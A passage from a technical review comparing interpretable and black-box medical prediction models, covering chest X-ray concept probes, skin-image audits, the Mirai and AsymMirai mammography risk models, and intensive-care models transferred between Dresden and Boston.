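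Only 97 different observations ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. A phrase about calcified walls of the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 of them, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including dependence on a ventilator. Drains, stents and other signs of treatment ranked highest for secondary cancer. For pneumonia and a few other diagnoses, all the top-ranked observations were signs of the disease or closely related to it.

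Calcified arteries are more common in older people, so the first group of probes may partly be estimating age. Those probes might still work at a hospital where age and diagnosis are similarly related. A probe that relies on drains and stents seems more likely to fail at another hospital, because hospitals differ in how they treat patients. Wu and colleagues call these observations "candidate" proxies because the ranking describes a whole probe and can't show what determined the prediction for any one patient.

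### Restricting a model to chosen observations

For each of 86 diagnoses, Wu and colleagues wrote rules that kept only observations directly or clinically associated with that diagnosis. They rebuilt the embedding from these observations and refitted the probes. Half of the restricted banks contained at most 1,744 observations, less than 0.5% of the full bank.

The average AUROC was 0.751 with the restricted banks and 0.741 with the full one. Compared with the full bank, the restricted banks gave a higher AUROC for 55 diagnoses and a lower one for 31. For pneumococcal pneumonia, AUROC rose from 0.744 to 0.794, while for heart failure it changed little, from 0.794 to 0.790. For hypovolaemia, a low volume of blood, it rose from 0.708 to 0.730 with only 56 observations.

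The restriction evidently did not reduce performance on patients from the same source. Its main purpose would be to help at hospitals where the correlations no longer hold, and testing whether it does would require diagnoses from another hospital's health records.

The restricted probes may also still be able to use the correlates. A restricted embedding is another linear transformation of the same 768 image numbers, and a bank of 1,744 observations is large enough, in principle, to preserve all of them. Restriction changes which patterns a probe can easily use, but scores named after effusions could still contain information about age, just as information leaks through the concept scores of a CBM. Training a second probe to predict age from the restricted embedding would be a simple check. The 56 observations for hypovolaemia are more restrictive because they can preserve at most 56 independent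 combinations of the image numbers.

### Auditing a black box with MONET

Concepts can also help explain why a black box fails at another hospital. MONET, published in 2024, learned from 105,550 pairs of skin images and text to score images for any named concept. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, a summary by MONET's developers, reports that they used it to audit over 70,000 skin images and found that the links between concepts and cancer differed between data sources. Redder lesions were more likely to be malignant in images from Barcelona but more likely to be benign in images from Vienna.

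The developers trained an ordinary deep network at each hospital and tested it at the other. The Vienna network's AUROC fell from 0.885 on its internal test to 0.707 in Barcelona, and the Barcelona network's fell from 0.844 to 0.741 in Vienna. To look for causes, the developers grouped the test images by appearance and used MONET to compare groups with many errors to similar groups with few. In one of the reddish groups from Barcelona, the Vienna network classified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign.

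The audit suggested a reason for the drop but did not reduce it. A concept model trained in Vienna could have learned the same rule about redness, just as additive models learned the asthma rule. The rule would have been visible in the model's weights, but nobody looking only at Vienna's data would have known it was wrong for Barcelona.

MONET's developers also tested the audit on 100 networks that they had trained with a deliberate shortcut. MONET ranked the right concept first in 59% of cases and among the top three in 89%. A case counted as a success if the concept appeared in the list for any of about 20 groups with many errors, so luck probably accounts for some of the successes.

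### When an audit misleads

An audit can produce a convincing list of concepts even when the model has learned nothing. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator of artificial skin images with a setting for each of seven findings on a melanoma checklist. They turned up one setting at a time and measured how a classifier's output changed.

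To test this audit, the researchers trained classifiers to detect one known finding. The audit failed with their first controls because several findings varied together in the training images. With better-matched images, it identified the right finding in all 28 classifiers. The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which have no real link to the images, and these too produced statistically significant responses and rankings. The two groups differed in the size of the response relative to the normal variation in each classifier's output. Real melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation setting about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones, though that setting also changed other findings, one of them more than pigmentation itself.

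The same check would help with ACT. Ranking 376,194 observations always puts one first, even for a probe trained on shuffled diagnoses. If the phrase about calcified arteries often came first for such probes, topping 20 real lists would mean much less.

Audits also depend on who labelled the concepts. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined SkinCon, a widely used set of skin images with concept labels. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that the labels recorded redness were 83% lower on dark skin than on light skin. A concept model trained on these labels repeated the pattern on unseen images. Comparing the model's output with the reference label reveals no error when both miss redness on a dark-skinned patient.

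## Breast-cancer risk from mammograms

Mirai is a deep network that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from a mammogram. AsymMirai keeps Mirai's early layers but bases its estimate only on differences between the left and right breast. Because the two models share these layers, comparing them isolates the effect of an interpretable final step better than the chest X-ray studies did. AsymMirai does slightly worse than Mirai at Emory University, where its final step was trained, and the gap has usually been larger elsewhere.

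### From two breasts to one score

A screening examination has four images, two of each breast from different angles. Mirai's encoder turns each image into a grid of numerical features. A transformer combines the four sets of features, and the last layers estimate the risk for each of the five years. Yala and colleagues, who introduced Mirai in *Toward robust mammography-based models for breast cancer risk* (2021), designed it to give consistent predictions across mammography machines.

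Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, discovered how much Mirai depends on asymmetry when they tried it on collections that showed only one breast. They used a mirror image of that breast in place of the missing one, and every risk estimate was low. When they then mirrored the images in complete examinations, Mirai gave low risks even to women with lesions that needed attention.

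AsymMirai therefore replaces the transformer with a direct comparison of the two breasts. Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, set out the calculation for each pair of matching views:

1. Flip one grid of features so that the two breasts line up, and take the difference at each position, D = |Z_right − Z_left|.
2. Within each small window, keep the largest difference for each feature. This gives a vector M and allows for slight misalignment.
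3. Multiply M by a table of learned weights W, and take the length of the result as the window's score, Δ = ‖WM‖.
4. Keep the highest score in the image, p. The window it came from is called the prediction window.

The final score is the average for the two angles, R = ½(p₁ + p₂).

In an invented example with two features, W leaves the differences unchanged. If the features at one position are (0.9, 0.2) in the right breast and (0.1, 0.2) in the left, the difference is (0.8, 0) and the score is 0.8. If both breasts have (0.9, 0.2), the score is 0. AsymMirai's score therefore can't reflect a sign of risk that is equally strong in both breasts, such as dense tissue throughout, while Mirai's can.

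A radiologist can overlay AsymMirai's scores on the mammogram as a heat map to see which area produced the result. The map shows where the breasts differ but not what the difference is, because the features come from a deep network and have no names.

### Results at Emory

Donnelly and colleagues used 210,067 examinations of 81,824 women from EMBED, a collection of mammograms from Emory, but many of these were training data. The comparison with Mirai used 41,988 examinations of 16,314 women who were not in the training data, 236 of whom developed cancer. Only 5,419 of the women had enough follow-up for the five-year test.

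| Years ahead | Mirai, AUROC (95% interval) | AsymMirai, AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) |
| 2 | 0.74 (0.70–0.78) | 0.69 (0.65–0.73) |
| 3 | 0.72 (0.69–0.76) | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) |
| 4 | 0.72 (0.69–0.75) | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) |
| 5 | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) |

The intervals overlap, but both models scored the same women, and a test that accounts for this found a significant difference in every year. The one-year figures are the hardest to interpret because some of those cancers were probably already present at the time of the mammogram.

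The choice of examinations affected the results as much as the choice of model. An earlier validation of Mirai at Emory reported a five-year AUROC of 0.76, but it included diagnostic mammograms, which doctors order to investigate a suspected problem. When Donnelly and colleagues removed these, the AUROC fell to 0.71.

AsymMirai's deficit varied between groups of women. The table gives AUROCs for three-year risk.

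| Group | Mirai | AsymMirai |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 0.71 (0.61–0.80) | 0.69 (0.60–0.78) |
| 50 to 70 | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) | 0.67 (0.62–0.71) |
| Over 70 | 0.67 (0.62–0.73) | 0.64 (0.59–0.70) |
| African American | 0.69 (0.64–0.74) | 0.63 (0.58–0.68) |
| White | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.73 (0.69–0.77) |

Both models ranked risk less accurately among African American women than among White women. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the shared encoder, because African American patients made up only 3.75% of its training data but 42% of the Emory data. AsymMirai's final step learned from Emory patients, yet its AUROC still differed by 0.10 between the two groups, compared with 0.08 for Mirai. This fits their explanation, although a difference in case mix could also contribute.

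### Which patients each part had seen

All of Mirai was trained on data from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* lists the training set as 210,819 examinations of 56,786 patients. AsymMirai uses Mirai's encoder, but Donnelly and colleagues trained its final step on a separate group of Emory patients.

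| Part | Training patients | Kind of test at Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | Boston | External |
| Mirai's final layers | Boston | External |
| AsymMirai's final step | Emory | Internal |

The Emory comparison was therefore external validation for Mirai but only partly so for AsymMirai. AsymMirai did worse despite its local training, so the 0.05 deficit may understate how much worse it would do than Mirai at a hospital new to both models.

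The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of interpretability. The two final steps were trained on different patients, and AsymMirai gives one score for all five years while Mirai gives a separate risk for each. But both models start with the same features, so a better encoder can't explain Mirai's lead. A more likely reason is that AsymMirai discards information. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for roughly half the variation in Mirai's estimates.

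### Shortcuts in the shared layers

If the encoder has learned a shortcut, both models can use it. In *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such shortcuts using 72,268 mammograms from New York University. They cut the images into patches, grouped the patches by their Mirai features, and fitted a logistic regression that predicted cancer within five years from how much of each group an image contained. Some of the groups with the largest weights showed dense tissue or tiny calcium deposits. Others consisted mostly of skin markers or metal clips left in the breast after a biopsy.

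A clip shows that a doctor once found something worth testing, so it may predict cancer well at a hospital that uses clips in the same way. Jia and colleagues fitted their own regression, so their result shows that the encoder's features contain this information but doesn't show how much Mirai's final layers use it. A clip in one breast also makes the two breasts look different, so AsymMirai could give it a high score. A radiologist would at least see the clip inside the prediction window and could discount the result.

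The encoder's performance may also depend on the mammography machine. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, reports a C-index (a version of AUROC that accounts for when cancers occur) of 0.63 on Hologic machines and 0.55 on IMS machines. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so the difference could be due to chance. If the encoder does work poorly on IMS images, AsymMirai will have the same problem.

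### What the heat map adds

Donnelly and colleagues used the heat maps to explain some false alarms. In one woman with implants, a technician had left the implant out of one image, and AsymMirai scored the resulting asymmetry as moderate risk. Mirai correctly gave this woman a low score. In another woman, poor positioning caused AsymMirai's false alarm. Mirai also ranked her risk above that of 84% of patients, but only AsymMirai's output showed where the problem was.

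The maps also seemed to identify women whose scores were more reliable. When the prediction window stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next, AsymMirai's three-year AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.68 overall. But this figure comes from 183 women, and only five of the 549 women with stable windows developed cancer at all. Donnelly and colleagues also chose the cut-off for "nearly the same place" after looking at the results, so the finding needs to be tested on new patients.

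A black box can provide similar information about location. In *Developing Informatics Frameworks for Evaluating Deep Learning Algorithms for Mammography*, Ramwala (2025) hid one patch of an image at a time from Mirai's later layers and measured how much the risk estimate changed. In 212 examinations of 68 women who later had cancer, the estimates depended mainly on small areas, often where the cancer later appeared. In other cases, the most influential patch showed overlapping blood vessels or a sharp edge between dense and fatty tissue. This method takes extra computation, but it explains the more accurate model directly.

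### Tests at other hospitals

Two later studies reported AUROCs for both models. *VMRA-MaR* (Sun, Thrun and Kampffmeyer, 2025) used data from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden on 873 women who had cancer and 7,850 who did not. *SideAge-RiskNet* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested both models on 4,480 examinations from Emory and 248 from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. The first two columns of figures below show the mean AUROC across the five yearly predictions.

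| Test | Mirai, average | AsymMirai, average | Deficit, average | Deficit, 1 year | Deficit, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory (Donnelly and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Emory (Ding and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Cedars-Sinai (Ding and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Karolinska (Sun and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

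AsymMirai performed worse than Mirai in every year of every test. Its average AUROC in Sweden was almost the same as in the original Emory test, but its deficit more than doubled because Mirai did much better there. The deficit was also larger in women with more dense tissue. At five years, it was 0.08 in the third with the least and 0.17 in the third with the most.

The Swedish result has two weaknesses. Sun and colleagues don't state whether they used the original AsymMirai or retrained its final step. They also report a C-index of 0.81 for AsymMirai, almost equal to Mirai's 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with its yearly AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.80.

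AsymMirai's average AUROC was 0.07 lower at Cedars-Sinai than in the same study's Emory test, and Mirai's was 0.09 lower. Although AsymMirai's performance fell less, it was still the worse model, and its five-year AUROC of 0.53 was close to chance. Its gap to Mirai was smaller at one year and larger at five years, but neither gap is reliable because the Cedars-Sinai test included only 248 examinations.

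A third study suggests that AsymMirai does much worse than Mirai at Boston Medical Center, which was not the source of Mirai's training data. Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt both models around a new encoder and trained them on the center's patients. The rebuilt AsymMirai had an AUROC 26% to 36% higher than the original's, but still below the rebuilt Mirai's 0.85. If those percentages are relative, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the original AsymMirai scored at most about 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the original Mirai.

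The readable model's deficit therefore probably grows outside Emory, and no test suggests that it disappears. How much it grows is uncertain. Ding and colleagues found a larger deficit at Emory itself than Donnelly and colleagues did, so the choice of examinations and how the images are prepared can change it by several points even at the same hospital. The deficit could plausibly grow elsewhere because AsymMirai's final step learned its weights from Emory patients, because the model depends on alignment and other technicians may position the breasts differently, or both.

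### Newer models with readable parts

Ghosh and colleagues measured the rebuilt AsymMirai's improvement on patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, so it does not show that the model would do well at a new hospital. The improvement also combines the effects of a new encoder, local training and a new method that trained the model partly to match Mirai's predictions. On two outside collections, from Vietnam and the United States, the rebuilt Mirai had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.79, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 for the original. Those tests measured detection of existing cancer, and the Vietnamese labels were radiologists' suspicions, not confirmed diagnoses.

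Ding and colleagues added an interpretable measurement, the apparent age of each breast, to a black-box risk model. They trained a network to estimate these ages, then gave them to a model that started from Mirai's encoder and was trained further at Emory. The ages raised the average AUROC from 0.816 to 0.817 at Emory and from 0.726 to 0.728 at Cedars-Sinai. They helped more with predicting which breast would develop cancer, raising the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83 at Cedars-Sinai. Even without the ages, the new model predicted risk much better than Mirai at both hospitals, so the ages accounted for almost none of that advantage.

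## Intensive-care patients in Dresden and Boston

Heart rate, blood tests and similar measurements already have names and units, so a model can use them without a deep network first detecting concepts in an image. On this kind of data, interpretable models did better than black boxes at a new hospital. Bohlen and colleagues trained six models on intensive-care patients in Dresden or Boston and tested them in the other city, for each of three outcomes. In all six comparisons, the best model from the other city was either logistic regression or an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

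### The patients and the models

The Dresden data cover surgical and anaesthetic intensive care at the city's university hospital. The Boston data come from MIMIC-IV, a public research database with records from five intensive-care units at one medical centre.

| | Dresden | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 25,062 | 94,458 |
| Years | 2004–2023 | 2008–2022 |
| Died in intensive care | 5.7% | 7.3% |
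| Stayed seven days or more | 9.2% | 14.3% |
| Returned within 72 hours of leaving | 7.8% | 6.5% |

The models predicted these three outcomes from 28 routine measurements, including age, weight, vital signs and blood tests. For death and long stays, each input was the patient's average over the first 24 hours. For readmission, it was the average over the last 24 hours, and the models also received the length of the stay. Bohlen and colleagues left out drugs, other treatments and the reason for admission because these vary more between hospitals. Leaving them out removed some likely shortcuts from every model, so black boxes that use full patient records might lose more performance than these did.

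Four of the models are interpretable: logistic regression, a single decision tree, an EBM and IGANN. IGANN is an additive model that builds its curves from small neural networks. The black boxes are XGBoost and an ordinary neural network. Bohlen and colleagues set aside a fifth of each hospital's data for testing and chose each model's settings by its AUROC on the home hospital's training data.

### How an EBM learns its curves

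Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, and *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describe how an EBM learns the curve for each measurement:

1. Divide each measurement's range into narrow bins, such as heart rates from 70 to 75.
2. Grow a shallow decision tree that uses only the first measurement to predict the current model's errors.
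3. Multiply the tree's output by a small number, such as 0.01, and add it to that measurement's curve.
4. Do the same for the next measurement. After the last one, return to the first, and continue for thousands of rounds.

Suppose patients with heart rates above 120 die more often than the model currently predicts, and the tree would raise the log-odds in that range by 1. The training algorithm raises the curve there by only 0.01 before moving to the next measurement. Because the steps are so small, the order of the measurements hardly matters, and two related blood tests can both contribute to a prediction. The EBM algorithm also repeats the training on random samples of the patients and averages the curves.

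The finished curves work as lookup tables. In an invented example, the starting log-odds are −2.75, which corresponds to a 6% risk of death. A heart rate of 75 contributes −0.3, a normal carbon dioxide level −0.2 and a high lactate level +0.9. The total is −2.35, which corresponds to a risk of about 9%. A doctor can see that the lactate level raised the risk.

Each tree uses one measurement, so the curves can't represent a risk that appears only when several measurements take particular values together. An EBM can add terms for selected pairs, but XGBoost and neural networks can learn much more complicated combinations, including some that hold at only one hospital.

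### Two measures of loss

Bohlen and colleagues calculated two losses for each model. The model-specific loss is the drop in AUROC. The comparative loss shows how much a hospital would give up by importing this model instead of the best of the six. With the sign arranged so that a loss is positive, it is

comparative loss = best imported model's AUROC at the new hospital − this model's AUROC there

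The best imported model therefore has a comparative loss of zero, however large its drop.

The table gives the drops in points, where one point is 0.01 of AUROC.

| Outcome | Trained in | Tested in | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Dresden | Boston | 6.5 (logistic regression) | 11.5 (neural network) |
| Death | Boston | Dresden | 6.1 (logistic regression) | 10.2 (neural network) |
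| Long stay | Dresden | Boston | 0.8 (logistic regression) | 8.9 (neural network) |
| Long stay | Boston | Dresden | 15.0 (logistic regression) | 20.1 (XGBoost) |
| Readmission | Dresden | Boston | 1.2 (decision tree) | 9.6 (neural network) |
| Readmission | Boston | Dresden | 4.3 (logistic regression) | 9.2 (XGBoost) |

A black box had the largest drop in performance in every test. The EBM had a comparative loss of zero in both directions for death, as did logistic regression for long stays. For readmission, the EBM was best in one direction and logistic regression in the other. Interpretability was evidently not enough to make a model the best at a new hospital, since the decision tree and IGANN never came first, although the tree had the smallest drop in one of the readmission tests.

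When tested at the hospital where it was trained, the EBM was nearly as accurate as XGBoost. For predicting death, its AUROC was 0.893 in Dresden and 0.876 in Boston, compared with 0.897 and 0.885 for XGBoost. But its advantage over the black-box models at a new hospital was less consistent than the overall result suggests. When Bohlen and colleagues ranked the six models by how much their performance in predicting readmission dropped, the EBM had an average rank of 4.0, close to the neural network's 4.6. The EBM still did well at the new hospital because it started from a higher AUROC.

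Even the best imported model, the EBM, predicted death substantially less well than models trained locally. Its AUROC fell at least as much as logistic regression's, so it can't have been higher than about 0.83 in Boston or 0.81 in Dresden. XGBoost models trained in those cities reached 0.885 and 0.897, respectively.

### Why long stays gave a lopsided result

Models that predicted long stays lost 15 to 20 points when transferred from Boston to Dresden, but only 1 to 9 points in the other direction. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that length of stay depends partly on hospital policy and doctors' judgement. A hospital with few free beds, for example, might move patients to an ordinary ward sooner.

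Policy can't explain all of the asymmetry, because the drop also depends on how predictable the outcome is at each hospital. The best locally trained model for long stays had an AUROC of 0.737 in Dresden and 0.784 in Boston, so long stays are harder to predict in Dresden. Allowing for that difference of 4.7 points reduces logistic regression's drop from 15.0 to about 10 points for the move to Dresden and raises it from 0.8 to about 5.5 points for the move to Boston, which leaves a much smaller asymmetry.

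The small drop of 0.8 points is misleading. With the same allowance, logistic regression had an AUROC of no more than 0.737 in Dresden, and so no more than 0.729 in Boston. That is at least five points below the best model trained there.

### When local data make outside data unnecessary

A hospital with some patient data can train its own model instead of importing one. To find out how much data this takes, Bohlen and colleagues trained models on between 250 and 16,000 Dresden patients to predict death. They then trained the same models on those patients plus 55,832 from Boston. The break-even point is the number of Dresden patients above which the model trained only on Dresden patients did better.

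| Model | Break-even point, Dresden patients | Approximate deaths among them |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 500 | 29 |
| EBM | 1,250 | 71 |
| XGBoost | 4,250 | 242 |

The last column is calculated from Dresden's death rate of 5.7%. At its break-even point, logistic regression had only about one death for each of its 28 measurements, which is very little to learn from. It still beat the version with Boston data, which suggests that the Boston data made that version worse.

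Logistic regression's low break-even point may be due as much to its difficulty with combined Boston and Dresden data as to its ability to learn from few patients. When the combined training set included 500 Dresden patients, they made up less than 1% of it. Logistic regression has only one weight for each measurement, so its weights would mostly reflect Boston. XGBoost can adapt better because it can learn a separate rule for patients whose measurements look typical of Dresden. Adding Dresden patients to the combined data helped XGBoost and the EBM most and logistic regression least.

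Each break-even point compares two versions of the same kind of model. To advise hospitals on which kind to use, Bohlen and colleagues instead looked at the local models' performance. They suggested logistic regression for about 250 to 2,000 patients, an EBM for 500 to 3,000, and XGBoost only above 4,500. They recommend outside models or data only for hospitals with almost no data of their own.

Two studies with more hospitals found that outside data remained useful until the local sample was much larger. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, divided 46 US hospitals into two groups and trained a logistic regression on one group to predict death. At the largest hospital in the other group, this model had an AUROC of 0.849. A logistic regression trained only on that hospital's patients started at 0.614 and reached only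 0.796 with 2,400 patients, nearly five times the break-even number in Dresden. Their models used 82 inputs instead of 28, which makes it harder to learn from a small local sample. All their hospitals were also in one country.

Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases with about 400,000 patients from three continents. They predicted kidney injury, failing circulation and two blood-test results with boosted trees, the same family as XGBoost. For five of the six main databases, outside data stopped helping only when a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. A model trained entirely elsewhere performed as well as one trained on roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients. For a Chinese children's hospital, however, a model trained elsewhere predicted blood-test results only as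 well as one trained on as few as 100 local patients.

Londschien and colleagues also used the local data differently. They trained the trees only on outside data, then kept the questions in each tree and moved the values at the ends of the branches part of the way towards those that best fitted the local patients. They used the local data to choose how far to move the values. With this method, even a small local sample can have a large influence.

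The thresholds of 500, 1,250 and 4,250 therefore come from simply adding one hospital's data to another's. A hospital that can get a model from many similar hospitals and adjust it locally would probably still benefit from it well above those thresholds.

### Comparing the curves from two hospitals

Bohlen and colleagues plotted how each measurement affected the predicted risk of death in models from Dresden and Boston. They read the effects directly from logistic regression and the EBM, and used SHAP to estimate them for XGBoost.

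Some measurements had almost the same relationship to predicted risk in both cities. In the EBMs, predicted risk was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute and at a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 mmHg, close to the middle of the normal range. Other measurements differed between the cities in their averages, how often they were missing, or their effect on the prediction.

| Measurement | Average, Dresden | Average, Boston | Missing, Dresden | Missing, Boston |
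|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 40.9 | 41.2 | 0.3% | 52.3% |
| Oxygen in the air the patient breathes | 30.7% | 54.7% | 1.3% | 46.4% |
| Albumin, a blood protein | 2.98 | 3.16 | 28.6% | 73.2% |
| Glasgow Coma Scale (consciousness) | 11.6 | 12.2 | 56.3% | 0.2% |
| Urea nitrogen | 41.4 | 26.3 | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The inspired-oxygen figure affected predicted risk in opposite ways at the two hospitals. In Dresden, patients who received less oxygen had a lower predicted risk, as expected, since sicker patients need more. In Boston, those who received less had a higher predicted risk. This is probably because the hospitals recorded the figure differently. Dresden seems to have entered 21%, the share of oxygen in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator, while Boston had no value for nearly half its patients.

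This difference could make a Boston model much less accurate in Dresden. A value of 21% is more than two standard deviations below the Boston average, so the model was trained on few patients with values this low. Logistic regression would extend its straight line down to 21% and assign extra risk to patients who are well enough to breathe ordinary air.

The problem with albumin was harder to spot because its values were similar in both hospitals. Boston models associated more albumin with a lower risk, which agrees with the medical literature, but Dresden models associated it with a higher risk. Bohlen and colleagues suspect a confounding factor in the Dresden data. Doctors may have given albumin infusions to the sickest patients, which would make a high level a sign of severe illness. Treatment also once made asthma seem to protect patients with pneumonia.

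Comparing averages can also reveal possible data problems before anyone trains a model. Average urea nitrogen was 57% higher in Dresden than in Boston, although creatinine, another marker of kidney function, was 25% lower. The patients may really have differed in this way, but some laboratories report urea instead of urea nitrogen, which gives a figure about 2.1 times as high for the same sample. The hospital's staff should therefore check which of the two was recorded.

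The ranges of the measurements in the two hospitals overlapped by more than 90%. Bohlen and colleagues note that such overlap usually suggests a model will transfer well, but they saw the reversed effects only when they compared curves from both hospitals. A hospital that receives a model without its training data can still inspect the model's curves and ask its doctors whether they make sense locally. A local EBM would give the hospital a second set of curves for comparison.

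### Why the black boxes lost more

The reversed effects don't explain the black boxes' larger drops in performance, because the interpretable models learned them too. Logistic regression, the EBM and XGBoost all learned opposite effects for inspired oxygen in Boston and Dresden, and the same was true of albumin. Bohlen and colleagues conclude that complex models also use subtle patterns that exist in only one hospital's data.

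This inference is reasonable, but they reached it by elimination and did not identify any such pattern. Limiting XGBoost to trees with a single question each would test it. That model can't combine measurements, so if its drop were smaller than the full version's, the combinations would be the likely cause. Retraining all six models without inspired oxygen and albumin would show how much of the drop those two measurements cause.

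Missing values are a plausible source of hidden patterns. Bohlen and colleagues excluded patients with more than half their measurements missing and filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) show in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* how filled-in values can distort a model. They trained EBMs on an older version of the Boston database, in which 60% of patients had no value for the P/F ratio, a measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen. Doctors often skip this test when a patient is clearly breathing well.

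When Chen and colleagues replaced missing ratios with the average, 323.6, the predicted risk of death fell sharply at that value, because most patients assigned it were healthy people who had never had the test. Someone with a measured ratio of 323 would wrongly receive the same low risk. Filling in missing ratios from similar patients, as in the Dresden study, instead spread the healthy patients over a wide range of low ratios and so made poor lung function look less dangerous. For urea, this method also produced many small spikes in the curve.

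Chen and colleagues note that models built from trees tend to learn such spikes, which a straight line or a smooth curve can't fit. This might partly explain why logistic regression usually had the smallest drop, but EBMs also consist of trees, and the EBM was the best imported model for predicting death. Missing values don't always distort a measurement's curve, either. Carbon dioxide pressure was missing for half the Boston patients, and its curve still matched the Dresden curve.

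*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tested whether the choice of measurements is a signal specific to each hospital. Information about which measurements staff had taken improved predictions of death in MIMIC-IV. When the model was used at other US hospitals, the same information made predictions slightly worse on average, with each hospital counted equally, and helped at only 48% of them. But when the training data came from many hospitals, the information helped both at new hospitals and in MIMIC-IV. A model may separate local habits from general patterns if it learns from enough hospitals, and each model in Bohlen and colleagues' main comparison learned from only one.

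The method of choosing settings may also have favoured simple models. XGBoost and neural networks have settings that limit how closely they fit the training data. These were chosen by performance at the original hospital, where ignoring a pattern that holds only there would not improve the results. A more tightly restricted XGBoost might have done slightly worse at that hospital and better at the new one.

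### How much two hospitals can show

Bohlen and colleagues trained five versions of each model on overlapping parts of the training data and tested each version on five parts of the test data, which gave 25 evaluations per model for each combination of training and test hospital. They ranked the six models in every evaluation and tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would allow. The EBM ranked first in every evaluation of imported models that predicted death.

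The 25 evaluations reuse the same patients, so they are not independent experiments. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their patients. The ranking method comes from Demšar (2006), who wrote about comparisons across many separate datasets and calls paired t-tests on cross-validation folds "overly confident". The small p-values show that the order of the models is stable for these patients in these two hospitals. Showing that the order holds in other hospitals would require data from more hospitals, not just more patients from these two.

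How surprising this result is depends on how many of the six comparisons are independent. If all six were independent and every model were equally likely to have the largest drop, the chance that one of the two black boxes would have it in every comparison would be about 1 in 700. But the three outcomes come from the same patients and records. If all three always gave the same result, there would be only two independent comparisons, and the chance would be 1 in 9.

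Performance can vary widely even among hospitals in one country. Johnson and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.933 when they tested one logistic regression at hospitals outside its training data. Some of that spread is chance, because the smaller hospitals had only about 500 patients. Still, testing at a single new hospital could easily make a model look much better or worse than it usually is. TU Dresden's announcement, *New publication in Healthcare Management Science* (2026), appropriately says only that simpler models can "often" be transferred more robustly.

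The study also measured only AUROC, so it can't show whether any of the imported models gave accurate risks. The model in Johnson and colleagues' study had a readable formula, yet the number of deaths ranged from 56% to 143% of the number it predicted, depending on the hospital. Training on several hospitals doesn't guarantee good calibration either. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) reports that deep networks trained on pooled intensive-care data often ranked patients as well as the best network from a single source, but frequently overestimated the patients' risk.

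A model trained in Boston could well overestimate risk in Dresden, because fewer patients die there and the reversed oxygen effect would raise the predicted risk for many patients breathing ordinary air. Dresden could use its own death rate to correct the average prediction, but patients on ordinary air would still rank too high for risk until someone also corrected the oxygen curve.

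## Heart-transplant and coagulation records

Bohlen and colleagues suspected that black boxes lost more performance between Dresden and Boston because they used complicated patterns found in only one hospital's data. One way to test this is to remove the most complicated patterns from a black box and measure the effect on new patients. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues did something close to this with PRiSM, a method that turns a trained model into a points chart. They predicted death within a year of a heart transplant, using US registry data on 50,356 adults.

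| Transplant years | Use | Patients | Died within a year | In intensive care before transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2016 | Training | 32,543 | 10.6% | 29.5% |
| 2017–2019 | Choosing settings | 8,558 | 8.6% | 39.4% |
| 2020–2022 | Temporal validation | 9,255 | 9.3% | 55.1% |

The rules for allocating donor hearts changed in 2018, and later recipients were sicker, so the last group of patients is a demanding test. Pigot and colleagues converted a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and two models that were already readable (a logistic regression and a published score called IMPACT).

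### From a black box to a points chart

PRiSM builds the chart in four steps:

1. Set one measurement, such as creatinine clearance (a marker of kidney function), to the same value for every training patient. Run the black box on the altered records and average the log-odds of death. The difference from the average on the real records is the effect of that value.
2. Do the same for each pair of measurements and subtract their two separate effects. What remains is the interaction.
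3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the actual deaths from these effects, with a penalty that reduces many of the weights to zero.
4. Draw each remaining effect as a scale of points.

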